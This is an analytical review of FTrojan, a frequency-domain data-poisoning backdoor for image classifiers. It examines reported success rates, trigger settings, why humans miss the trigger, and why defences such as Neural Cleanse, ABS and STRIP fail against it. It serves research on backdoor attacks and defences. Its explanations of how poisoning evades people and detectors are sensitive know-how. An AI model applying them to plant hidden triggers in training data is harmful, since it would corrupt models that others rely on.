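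The evidence also applies more directly to FTrojan's band (31, 31) than to its band (15, 15). Wang, Wu and colleagues used the Fourier transform, in which (15, 15) corresponds to a distance of about 10.6 from zero frequency and (31, 31) to about 21.9. They separated low from high frequencies at distances of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Band (31, 31) fell in the high-frequency part every time, but (15, 15) did so only for the cuts at 4 and 8.

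### How quickly backdoors take hold

The training loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the labels. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss separately for clean and poisoned images. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images in all nine cases. For six of the attacks, including BadNets and Blend, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs, or passes through the training set. The sine-wave attack SIG was among the three slower ones. Networks also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster.

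Li, Koren and colleagues argue that any successful backdoor must be easy to learn, because the attacker would otherwise need many more poisoned images. A defender can therefore look for images whose loss falls unusually early. But Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, note that some clean images have a loss as low as the poisoned ones. Their defence repeatedly trains a network on the images with the lowest loss, which strengthens the network's backdoor and makes the poisoned images easier to identify.

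Neither study tested FTrojan, and networks learn different backdoors differently. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured how much information a network's internal representations carried during training and found different patterns for different attacks. Networks probably learn FTrojan's trigger quickly, but these experiments do not establish that.

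### Results on five datasets

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan on five image collections. The table gives the results for the default settings, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The networks for the three collections of small images consist of a few convolutional layers ("conv") and one or two fully connected ones ("dense"). ResNet50 is a much deeper standard design.

| Dataset | Classes | Training / test images | Network | Accuracy without attack | BA | ASR |
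|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 2 conv, 2 dense | 99.40% | 99.36% | 99.94% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 6 conv, 1 dense | 97.20% | 96.63% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 6 conv, 1 dense | 87.12% | 86.05% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet subset | 16 | 20,567 / 1,315 | ResNet50 | 79.60% | 78.63% | 99.38% |
| PubFig subset | 60 | 5,274 / 800 | ResNet50 | 89.50% | 88.62% | 99.83% |

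The default attack's five results average an ASR of 99.67% and a loss of 0.71 percentage points in clean accuracy. The paper reports 98.78% and 0.56 points for the default attack, but those figures are the means of all 23 results in its table, which also covers four variants with other bands or colour channels.

Some of the accuracy losses are too small to mean much. The 0.88-point loss on PubFig is seven faces out of 800. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, but one experiment in its preprint gives some indication of how large the variation may be. To test a defence, Wang and colleagues used a backdoored GTSRB network with a BA of 97.56%, higher than the clean network's 97.20% in the main results. Its ASR was only 88.62%, more than ten points below the main result, and they don't explain the gap.

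According to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of 12 attacks and 16 defences, attack performance often varies widely when researchers repeat an experiment with a different random set of poisoned images. In its tests of four attacks, the choice of images mattered at an injection rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%.

A separate test supports the high success rate on CIFAR-10. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) used a different network, VGG19, to compare FTrojan with their own attack in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*. FTrojan's attack success rate was 99.99% at an injection rate of 3%, 99.10% at 5% and 100% at 10%.

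FTrojan's lead over older attacks is less certain. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, BadNets reached 94.80%, SIG 95.76%, and Refool, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger, 73.20%. Hammoud and Ghanem cite higher figures from an earlier paper, 99.47% for SIG and 89.79% for Refool at the same injection rate. The ranking evidently depends on the network and on how carefully the researchers set up each rival attack.

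### How many images and how strong a trigger

Wang and colleagues varied the injection rate from 0.01% to 10% on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) was high on both datasets at injection rates of 1% and above, and on CIFAR-10 it was already high at 0.1%, or 50 images. Accuracy on clean images (BA) changed little over a wide range of injection rates.

Hammoud and Ghanem's own attack changes the frequencies to which a clean network is most sensitive, and its success can rise abruptly as more of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the ASR rose from 1.54% at an injection rate of 0.1% to 72.31% at 0.2% and 99.44% at 1%. On GTSRB, it was already 71.12% at 0.1%. This attack therefore needed more poisoning on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB, whereas FTrojan needed less, which suggests that which dataset is easier to attack depends on the attack.

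Wang and colleagues tried trigger magnitudes from 1 to 50 and found that the ASR was high above a certain threshold. Rounding the finished image to whole numbers completely erases a trigger of magnitude 1 or 2, which may partly explain the threshold.

An attacker can compensate for fewer poisoned images with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive this trade-off for a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes of data, each varying around its mean in a bell-shaped distribution. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$ and changes the labels. When $\pi$ is small, the strength needed for a given success rate is

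$$\alpha \propto \frac{1}{T\sqrt{\pi}}\ \text{ for a linear classifier},\qquad \alpha \propto \frac{1}{T\,\pi^{1/4}}\ \text{ for one that learns a feature},$$

where $T=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the clean data vary within a class. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, a linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, but a classifier that learns a feature needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. The learned feature in this model is the square of a weighted sum, so it responds to the trigger's pattern regardless of sign, much like the pooled filter responses in a convolutional network.

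The model also suggests that BA barely falls because, for small $\pi$, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. Seddik and Seddik found the predicted trade-off in experiments with data modelled on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though with two classes at a time. When they also trained an ordinary network, a weaker trigger was enough if the network's features could adapt to the data.

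### Which channels and how many blocks

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the trigger directly to the red, green and blue channels. This variant was the weakest, with ASRs of 92.05% on GTSRB, 95.99% on CIFAR-10, 95.46% on ImageNet and 99.25% on PubFig. The default attack averages 99.61% on the same four datasets. They suggest that frequencies are "more messy" in the RGB channels.

The colour formulas suggest that the network learns the trigger more easily in chrominance, where photographs have less fine detail. Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so most fine detail lies in brightness. The RGB variant adds the same pattern to all three colours, which makes pixels lighter or darker but leaves their chrominance almost unchanged, so the detail in brightness can hide the trigger from the network. Consistent with this explanation, a variant that adds the trigger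 to Y, U and V, and therefore includes chrominance, averages 99.41%.

On large images the attacker can mark only some of the 49 blocks. Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and obtained these results:

| Marked blocks | ImageNet BA | ImageNet ASR | PubFig BA | PubFig ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.75% | 15.5% | 81.38% | 9.62% |
| 9 | 77.38% | 90.63% | 88.12% | 99.85% |
| 16 | 76.25% | 98.75% | 86.01% | 99.25% |
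| 25 | 75.12% | 99.88% | 84.38% | 99.00% |
| 36 | 78.38% | 98.88% | 87.00% | 99.75% |
| 49 | 78.63% | 99.38% | 88.62% | 99.83% |

The attack fails with four blocks and works with nine, which cover less than a fifth of the image. This threshold may arise partly because ResNet50 averages its features over the whole image before the final decision, so four marked blocks contribute only about 8% of that average.

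BA does not follow this pattern. On ImageNet, it is 4.5 points below the clean network's with 25 blocks, a far larger loss than with all 49. On PubFig, the largest loss, 8.1 points, occurs with four blocks, where the backdoor doesn't work. This may be because the network still has to fit about 260 wrongly labelled faces and, without a usable trigger, must memorise them one by one. But BA on ImageNet does not drop with four blocks, so memorisation cannot be the full explanation.

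### Why low frequencies work less well

The choice of band has a large effect. Wang and colleagues tested nine more bands with the other settings unchanged. The table runs from coarse patterns to fine ones and also includes the two default bands, each used alone.

| Band | GTSRB ASR | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB BA | CIFAR-10 BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 44.71% | 70.85% | 94.79% | 84.59% |
| (2, 6) | 81.49% | 84.16% | 94.60% | 84.12% |
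| (8, 8) | 77.11% | 13.72% | 95.77% | 82.79% |
| (12, 12) | 96.65% | 90.36% | 97.11% | 86.44% |
| (12, 16) | 91.75% | 99.36% | 96.69% | 86.95% |
| (15, 15) | 98.59% | 99.90% | 96.91% | 86.90% |
| (8, 20) | 94.63% | 96.91% | 96.11% | 85.49% |
| (20, 20) | 95.21% | 99.71% | 96.60% | 85.95% |
| (24, 24) | 94.27% | 99.58% | 96.62% | 86.76% |
| (28, 28) | 98.73% | 99.94% | 96.66% | 86.95% |
| (31, 31) | 99.12% | 99.90% | 96.63% | 86.90% |

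The supplement's text lists (8, 16) among the low bands, but its table has (2, 6) instead.

Masking probably explains the weak results at the top of the table. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so an extra 30 in a low band is small compared with the differences between clean images. Many clean images with other labels will have a similar coefficient by chance, so a high value doesn't reliably indicate the target label. BA is also lowest for the three coarsest bands on both datasets, as one would expect if masking left the network to fit wrongly labelled images without a clear trigger.

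In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, if clean images vary along the trigger's direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of other directions, then $T=1/\sigma$ and the strength the attacker needs is proportional to $\sigma$. They contradict these formulas in their commentary, where they claim that directions with large variation are easier for the attacker. Their main image experiments don't show which is right, because they use only the direction of greatest variation.

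Masking does not explain every result, however. Natural variation should be weaker at (8, 8) than at (4, 4), so the trigger should be easier to learn at (8, 8). This was true on GTSRB, but on CIFAR-10 the ASR was 70.85% at (4, 4) and only 13.72% at (8, 8), barely above the roughly 10% expected without a backdoor. Band (2, 6) is also among the coarsest, yet it reached 84.16% on CIFAR-10, not far below the 90.36% at (12, 12).

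Random flips during training cannot explain these exceptions, because all nine additional bands have even indices, and patterns with even indices look the same after a flip.

Chance is a more plausible explanation, since a small difference between training runs can decide the outcome when a trigger is close to the threshold. In one of Hammoud and Ghanem's experiments, a trigger made from the frequencies to which a clean network is least sensitive had an ASR of 0.31% at an injection rate of 1% and 92.81% at 2%. Testing the masking explanation properly would require measuring how much each chrominance coefficient varies in clean images and repeating the training several times for each band, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing either.

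Hammoud and Ghanem also found that the choice of frequency matters when the total change to the image is about the same. On ImageNet at a 1% injection rate, their trigger at the frequencies the network was most sensitive to had an ASR of 87.74% with a PSNR of 47.3 dB. Two triggers at random frequencies, with PSNRs of 47.6 and 46.6 dB, reached only 53.91% and 56.88%. They conclude that a backdoor is easiest to plant in frequencies the network already relies on. Their attack replaces coefficients instead of adding to them, which removes the image's own variation in those bands. Simple masking therefore cannot explain their result. Some later attacks deliberately use low frequencies.

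### When the labels stay correct

FTrojan also has a clean-label version. Its difficulty, as with SIG, is that the network can classify the poisoned images correctly without using the trigger. To address this on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the magnitude from 30 to 50 and altered each image with an adversarial perturbation before adding the trigger.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that makes a classifier more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues computed it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a limit. The perturbation makes the object harder to recognise by its own features, so using the trigger reduces the network's training error more. The attacker needs a trained classifier to compute the perturbation, but does not need one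 for the ordinary version of FTrojan.

The default mix of bands reached an ASR of 97.69%, with a BA of 84.90%, compared with 87.12% for the clean network. This drop in accuracy is about twice that of the version with changed labels. The attack may also have used many poisoned images. According to the supplement, all other settings stayed the same. If the 5% injection rate still refers to the whole training set, the attacker marked 2,500 images, half of the target class.

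Used alone, the high band, (31, 31), reached 94.89%, but the middle band, (15, 15), reached only 53.33%. With changed labels, which made the task easier, both had reached 99.90%, so no difference showed. Masking would explain the gap. Photographs vary more at (15, 15) than at (31, 31), which would make the trigger harder to pick out there, and a network that can already classify the images correctly gains little from learning such a trigger.

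## Why people do not notice the trigger

FTrojan's trigger is hard to see because it changes each pixel very little, consists of fine patterns, and changes colour much more than brightness. How much each property helps hide the trigger depends on the screen, the viewing distance and whether the viewer enlarges the image.

### Small changes

Vision scientists measure how faint a pattern is by its contrast, which is how far its light rises and falls from the average, as a fraction of that average. On a mid-grey area of an ordinary screen, raising a pixel's value by one level increases its light by about 1.7%. SIG's wave is 20 levels high, so its contrast is about a third. If FTrojan added one coefficient of magnitude 30 to the brightness channel, the resulting change of 1.875 levels would have a contrast of about 3.2%.

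Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured how faint a pattern people can see. They showed about 20 viewers a small striped patch in one quadrant of a screen and asked which quadrant it was in, adjusting the contrast to find the level at which each viewer was right about 81% of the time. Under the best conditions, viewers reliably detected a brightness pattern with a contrast of 2% to 3%. A single FTrojan wave in the brightness channel would therefore be close to the limit of visibility even if its fineness and colour did not make it harder to see.

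### Fine patterns

The eye's sensitivity also depends on how fine a pattern is. Fineness is usually measured in cycles per degree, the number of complete waves in one degree of the visual field. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast a viewer can detect, so a viewer with a sensitivity of 50 can detect contrast as low as 2%.

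Wuerger and colleagues found that sensitivity to brightness patterns was highest at 1 to 2 cycles per degree and declined for both coarser and finer patterns. Sensitivity to colour patterns was highest for the coarsest ones and fell as patterns became finer. The table gives values calculated from the curves they fitted at a screen luminance of 200 candelas per square metre.

| Pattern | 0.5 cycles per degree | 2 cycles per degree | 6 cycles per degree |
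|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 26 | 47 | 24 |
| Red–green | 502 | 223 | 37 |
| Yellow–violet | 61 | 18 | 2 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers measured contrast by the response of the eye's cone cells, and a large red–green change on a screen produces only a small change in that response. The decline along each row is more informative. Between 0.5 and 6 cycles per degree, sensitivity falls by about 93% for red–green and 97% for yellow–violet, whereas sensitivity to brightness at 6 cycles per degree is still half its peak.

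Where FTrojan's patterns fall on these curves depends on their size on the screen. Each checkered pattern is the sum of two diagonal waves, with 0.33 cycles per pixel for band (15, 15) and 0.69 for band (31, 31). Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, give 65 pixels per degree for a 2024 iPad Pro held 35 cm away. On that screen, a CIFAR-10 image has the following frequencies, in cycles per degree:

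| Enlargement | Image width | (15, 15) | (31, 31) | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 mm | 21.5 | 44.5 | 12.2 |
| 4 times | 12 mm | 5.4 | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 8 times | 24 mm | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 times | 48 mm | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

These frequencies are proportional to the viewing distance. The figures assume that the software enlarges each pixel into a uniform square. Smoothing the image during enlargement weakens the finest pattern, and shrinking the image mostly cancels that pattern by averaging neighbouring pixels.

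Without enlargement, both FTrojan patterns are much finer than the patterns the eye sees best. However, a CIFAR-10 image is then only 3 mm wide, so a person checking it would enlarge it. At 8 times the original size, the (15, 15) pattern is close to the eye's peak sensitivity to brightness differences. The fineness of the trigger therefore gives little protection on small images, which most of FTrojan's published tests used. It helps more on a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, which is 21 mm wide on the same screen without enlargement.

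### Colour in place of brightness

In the standard YCbCr conversion for JPEG images, adding $p$ to both chrominance channels changes red by $1.402p$, green by $-1.058p$ and blue by $1.772p$. Y stays the same before rounding and clipping, as it does with the supplement's weights.

Brightness on the screen can vary even when Y is constant, because the eye responds to light rather than pixel values. On an ordinary screen, green contributes about 72% of the luminance, red 21% and blue 7%. With these weights, one coefficient of magnitude 30 changes the luminance of a mid-grey area by about 1%, which is a third of the change it would cause in the brightness channel and about half the lowest contrast that viewers detected. Wuerger and colleagues also found that the threshold is lower for larger patterns, so the trigger could come close to visibility in a large, plain area such as an enlarged sky.

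The remaining change is in colour, and the eye is poor at seeing fine colour patterns. A smaller experiment with five viewers, in *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex*, produced curves of the same shape. Sensitivity to brightness peaked at 2 cycles per degree, and sensitivity to both kinds of colour pattern declined as the patterns became finer. Enlarging the image therefore makes the colour part of the trigger easier to see as well.

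The eye sees less fine detail in colour than in brightness, but the gap depends on the colours. Ashraf and colleagues moved a screen towards and away from 18 viewers to find the highest resolution at which they could still see a high-contrast pattern. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red–green and 53 for yellow–violet. JPEG and most video formats often store colour at half the resolution of brightness, and these results cast doubt on that practice for red–green detail. They also weaken Wang and colleagues' argument that the eye is less sensitive to chrominance, because FTrojan's trigger raises red and blue and lowers green, which gives it a red–green component.

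Some of the apparent sharpness of red–green vision may come from differences in brightness. Wuerger and colleagues found that viewers detected the finest colour patterns better than a purely chromatic curve predicted. They attributed this to small brightness differences that remain because people's eyes differ and because the lens focuses different colours at slightly different distances. Ashraf and colleagues did not adjust their colours for each viewer either, so their limit describes what people see on real screens more than the acuity of colour vision alone. Their limit also applies to strong patterns, while faint ones become invisible at a much lower resolution.

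People see colour detail best when they look straight at it. In Ashraf and colleagues' experiment, the resolution limit ten degrees from the centre of gaze was 2.3 times lower than at the centre for brightness, but almost 5 times lower for both kinds of colour pattern. A fine colour trigger is therefore even harder to notice when someone scans a page of thumbnails, because they see most of the images away from the centre of gaze.

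Placing the trigger in colour also has a disadvantage for the attacker. According to *What is visible across the visual field?*, patterns interfere with each other much more when both are in the same channel of human vision than when one is in brightness and the other in colour. The brightness texture of grass or hair would therefore hide FTrojan's trigger less well than it would hide an equally visible pattern in brightness.

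### Predicting the PSNR from the trigger's energy

Because the DCT preserves energy, we can calculate the PSNR without adding the trigger to any images. Wang and colleagues don't do this calculation, so it is an independent check on their figures.

Two coefficients of magnitude 30 in a 32 × 32 block give a mean square of 1.76 in each chrominance channel. The standard conversion to RGB multiplies this by

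$$\frac{1.402^2+1.058^2+1.772^2}{3}\approx 2.08,$$

which makes the mean squared error 3.65 and the PSNR

$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{3.65}\approx 42.5\text{ dB}.$$

The same calculation for smaller blocks gives the predictions in the table. The reported values are for CIFAR-10, and the last column is the difference in mean squared error between the reported and predicted values.

| Block | Predicted MSE | Predicted PSNR | Reported PSNR | Extra MSE |
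|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3.65 | 42.5 dB | 40.9 dB | 1.6 |
| 16 × 16 | 14.6 | 36.5 dB | 36.1 dB | 1.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 58.4 | 30.5 dB | 30.3 dB | 2.3 |

The gap is 1.6 dB for the largest blocks and only 0.2 dB for the smallest, but the extra error is similar in all three cases. The extra error for the smallest blocks is uncertain by about 0.7 because the paper gives PSNR to one decimal place. A roughly constant extra error of about 1.5, regardless of trigger strength, would explain all three results to within about 0.1 dB.

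Rounding during the colour conversion is a likely source of the extra error. Rounding to the nearest whole number at each step would add only about 0.3, but software that drops the fractions can add more than 1 because those errors all go in the same direction. FTrojan's RGB variant supports this explanation, since it needs no colour conversion and matched its predicted PSNR.

The comparison also suggests that the experiments used the standard colour-conversion weights or something close to them. The weights printed in the supplement, even with their signs corrected, would give 44.8, 38.8 and 32.7 dB. The extra error would then have to rise from about 3 to 26 as the blocks got smaller, which rounding can't explain.

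The predictions show why the same magnitude is more visible in smaller blocks. Halving the side of a block lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. One coefficient of magnitude 30 changes the luminance of a mid-grey area by about 1% with 32 × 32 blocks and about 4% with 8 × 8 blocks. The 4% change is above the threshold of 2% to 3% for patterns of the most visible size. The SSIM that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 also falls with the smaller blocks, from 0.995 to 0.954.

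PSNR also falls predictably as the trigger's magnitude rises. Raising the magnitude from 30 to 50 should lower PSNR by 4.4 dB. The clean-label version of FTrojan, which uses a magnitude of 50 and also perturbs the image, scored 36.0 dB, 4.9 dB below the ordinary version.

### Comparison with older attacks

Wang and colleagues compared FTrojan with BadNets, SIG, Refool and IAB, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. They used PSNR, SSIM and a measure they call the inception score (IS), for which lower values are better.

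| Attack | PSNR, GTSRB | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | IS, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 24.9 | 23.8 | 0.941 | 0.149 |
| SIG | 25.3 | 25.2 | 0.871 | 1.905 |
| Refool | 19.1 | 17.3 | 0.769 | 0.910 |
| IAB | 23.8 | 13.2 | 0.829 | 2.240 |
| FTrojan | 40.9 | 40.9 | 0.995 | 0.135 |

FTrojan has the best score in every column. Its PSNR is at least 15 dB higher than any other attack's, so its mean squared error is at least 36 times smaller. This is strong evidence that FTrojan changes the pixels much less than these attacks do, but weaker evidence about what people can see.

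Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, remeasured FTrojan on 500 random test images per dataset and obtained a similar PSNR of 41.2 dB on CIFAR-10. But BadNets had a PSNR of 36.7 dB in their test, nearly 13 dB more than in Wang and colleagues'. A patch's PSNR depends on its size and on how much it differs from the pixels it covers, so part of FTrojan's lead over BadNets depends on the choice of patch.

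### Where the scores mislead

Two of the three reasons people miss the trigger are its fineness and its colour, and scores such as PSNR take little account of either. When Wang and colleagues used the (15, 15) and (31, 31) patterns separately on CIFAR-10, each had a PSNR of 43.5 dB, although the eye is less sensitive to the finer (31, 31) pattern.

PSNR also gives red, green and blue equal weight. The variant that marks the RGB channels directly scored higher than the default attack on all four colour datasets:

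| Dataset | PSNR, U and V | PSNR, RGB | SSIM, U and V | SSIM, RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 40.9 | 45.8 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.9 | 45.7 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | 37.7 | 40.4 | 0.727 | 0.784 |
| PubFig | 37.7 | 41.3 | 0.802 | 0.861 |

Both versions of the FTrojan paper claim that marking the RGB channels lowers fidelity. Of the three measures, only IS gives any support for this, and only on ImageNet and PubFig. PSNR is higher for the RGB variant because it avoids the colour conversion, which roughly doubles the squared error. Yet this variant changes luminance about three times as much as the default attack. Wang and colleagues may well be right that chrominance hides the trigger better from people, but their PSNR and SSIM figures favour the RGB variant.

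The paper also tests adding the trigger to Y, U and V together, and reports lower fidelity for this variant. At magnitude 30, its PSNR should be about 39 dB on any dataset, but the reported values at that magnitude are 36.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and 25.7 dB on GTSRB. Something other than the trigger must have added a large error on GTSRB. Brightness values that passed 255 and wrapped round to 0 would have this effect, but the paper doesn't mention this happening. The reported scores therefore probably exaggerate how much worse the trigger looks when it includes brightness.

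SSIM has problems of its own. FTrojan's SSIM on ImageNet is only 0.727, lower than any of the older attacks' scores on CIFAR-10.

The reported SSIM is too low to fit the rest of the results. With the SSIM formula and constants in the supplement, the error implied by a PSNR of 37.7 dB should give an SSIM of about 0.84 even on a blank grey image, where added texture lowers SSIM most. Real photographs should score higher. The reported value probably comes from different constants, differently scaled pixel values or a mistake. Qiao and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.993 for FTrojan on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of smaller ImageNet pictures, and 0.990 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, at a PSNR of about 42 dB.

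Images with only some blocks marked show the same discrepancy. Marking nine of the 49 blocks is enough for an attack success rate above 90% on ImageNet, and at that setting Wang and colleagues report a PSNR of 47.2 dB but an SSIM of only 0.929.

Even a correctly calculated SSIM can rank triggers in the wrong order. In Qiao and colleagues' test on CelebA, the BadNets patch scored 0.995, slightly better than FTrojan, and in Wang and colleagues' test BadNets outscored SIG. SSIM also treats the red, green and blue channels as three separate grey images, so it can't distinguish a change in colour from a change in brightness.

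The third measure, IS, differs from the usual inception score, which rates a collection of generated images for clarity and variety. Wang and colleagues give the original image $x$ and the marked image $y$ to Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and compare the probabilities $\phi_i$ that it assigns to each of 1,000 classes:

$$\text{IS}(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\phi_i(x)\log\frac{\phi_i(x)}{\phi_i(y)}.$$

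One measure compares the class probabilities that another network assigns to an image with and without the trigger, and is zero if they are identical. It is a poor substitute for human perception. On CIFAR-10, BadNets' white block scored 0.149 and FTrojan 0.135, almost the same, although a white block is easy to see. Qiao and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to the two images and is intended to match human judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan scored 0.0006 and BadNets 0.0012, where lower means more similar, but LPIPS doesn't take viewing distance into account.

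### No test with human viewers

Neither version of the FTrojan paper reports a test with human viewers, and there appears to be no later one. Wang and colleagues claim that triggers in the middle and high bands cause no identifiable visual abnormalities at magnitudes up to 100, but they support this with example images. At magnitude 100, the pixel that changes most would gain about 15 levels of red and 19 of blue and lose 11 of green. One coefficient alone would change the luminance of a mid-grey area by about 3.5%, which viewers should be able to detect if the area is plain and they enlarge the image enough.

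*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test of whether people can spot poisoned images, though for a different attack. The researchers told 20 participants about typical backdoor triggers, then showed them 200 groups of five images for each dataset, with one poisoned image in each group. The participants did no better than random guessing, which picks the wrong image 80% of the time.

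A similar test of FTrojan would need to control the screen, viewing distance and enlargement, since a trigger that people miss in a thumbnail might be visible at 16 times the size. It would also need to specify whether viewers can see the clean original. A person checking a training set normally has no original, which makes the task much harder than finding the difference between two versions of the same picture.

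## Defences that look for a small patch or a few guilty neurons

Software may still detect a trigger that people can't see. Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan against five published defences, and none stopped the attack. Neural Cleanse and ABS examine a trained network, STRIP examines each image as it arrives, Februus repairs images, and Neural Attention Distillation repairs the network. Wang and colleagues argue that these defences rely on the trigger occupying a small region or acting through a few neurons, while FTrojan's trigger covers the whole image. This explanation fits some of the results better than others.

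### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign any image to that class. A backdoor is a shortcut, so the target label should need a much smaller change than the other classes. The change has the form

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $t$ is a pattern of colours, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The size of the change is the sum of all the mask values.

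The abnormality index then measures how far the size for one class lies from the median of all classes. It divides this distance by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which equals one standard deviation for normally distributed data. If the median size is 70 and the median absolute deviation is 10, a class with a size of 15 has an index of 55 / 14.8, or 3.7. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

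Neural Cleanse gave networks with FTrojan's backdoor scores of 1.62 on GTSRB and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.33 and 1.25 for clean networks. Wang and colleagues say it failed to detect the backdoor because the trigger is spread across the image, while Neural Cleanse works best on small, fixed triggers.

However, a faint mask over the whole image can have the same size as a solid mask over a few pixels. With the standard colour conversion, FTrojan's default trigger changes the blue channel most, by about 1.9 levels on average. On a mid-grey image, that is 1.5% of the way to 0 or 255, so a mask value of about 0.015 is enough. Over 1,024 pixels, the mask adds up to about 15. By Neural Cleanse's measure, that is about as small as a solid 4 × 4 patch like the one in BadNets, whose mask adds up to 16. The formula can only approximate FTrojan's trigger, because pulling each pixel towards a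 fixed colour changes bright and dark pixels by different amounts.

The search itself may fail. Finding FTrojan's trigger requires the correct direction for a tiny change at each of hundreds of pixels, and the search may converge on some other pattern first.

Two networks are also too few to estimate a detection rate, especially with one index as high as 1.85. *BAN* (2024), which introduces a later defence, reports tests on 20 backdoored GTSRB networks for each attack. Neural Cleanse detected all 20 with a BadNets patch but only 8 with WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Testing a single WaNet network could therefore have shown either success or failure.

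Results for other frequency triggers differ too. Qiao and colleagues report that their low-frequency trigger evades Neural Cleanse. *3S-Attack* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse can detect its trigger, which also changes only a small set of frequency components. Placing a trigger in the frequency domain is therefore not enough to defeat Neural Cleanse. *3S-Attack* also reports detection by Activation Clustering, which looks for separate groups among a network's internal responses to images of the same class.

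### ABS

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for neurons that control the output. It raises the activity of one neuron at a time and checks whether this strongly favours one label whatever the input. It then reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious neurons, adds it to clean images and measures how many of them receive that label. A high success rate indicates a backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger had a success rate of 0 on both the backdoored network and a clean one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trigger spread over the image affects many neurons, so no single neuron stands out.

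A trigger that covers the whole image can still involve only a few filters, because a single small filter can respond to FTrojan's fine checkerboard wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues could have measured whether the backdoor depends on a few filters or many, but they don't report doing so.

The evidence is also limited to CIFAR-10, because the ready-made program released for ABS ran only on that dataset. Wang and colleagues don't report running it on a BadNets network trained in the same way, so it is hard to tell whether ABS failed because of FTrojan's trigger or because ABS didn't suit their network.

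### STRIP

STRIP checks images while the classifier is in use. It blends the incoming image with several clean ones and records the network's predictions. If a picture of a dog is blended with a lorry and then with a cat, the predictions are normally uncertain. But if the picture has a patch that survives the blending, the network keeps predicting the target label with confidence. STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy,

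$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. STRIP rejects images whose entropy falls below a chosen boundary.

Wang and colleagues set STRIP's decision boundary at 0.133 for GTSRB and 0.30 for CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, STRIP accepted 98.0% of the triggered images and rejected 4.10% of the clean ones, so it rejected clean images about twice as often as triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 77.4% of the triggered images and rejected 10.95% of the clean ones.

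They explain this by saying that blending changes the image's frequencies dramatically and makes the trigger ineffective. But the DCT is linear. If the incoming image has weight $w$ and the clean image $y$ has weight $1-w$, a triggered coefficient becomes

$$w\,(X+m)+(1-w)\,Y = wX+(1-w)Y+wm,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the coefficients of the two images and $m$ is the trigger's magnitude. Blending scales the trigger by $w$ and adds part of the other image's coefficient. With equal weights, a trigger of magnitude 30 becomes one of magnitude 15.

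The other image's coefficient is unlikely to hide the trigger. If the coefficients of clean images vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, those of an equal blend have a standard deviation of only $0.71\sigma$. The network already detects the trigger in nearly every unblended image, where the natural variation is larger.

The trigger's loss of strength in a blend is a better explanation. Suppose the trigger-band coefficient averages 0 in clean images and 30 in triggered ones, and the network has learned a cut-off of 15. Blending a triggered image equally with a clean one brings the average down to 15, so about half of the blends fall below the cut-off. The network's predictions on the blends become uncertain, the entropy rises, and STRIP accepts the image. A white patch also loses half its contrast in a blend, but it starts more than a hundred levels brighter than a mid-grey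 background, so it remains easy to recognise.

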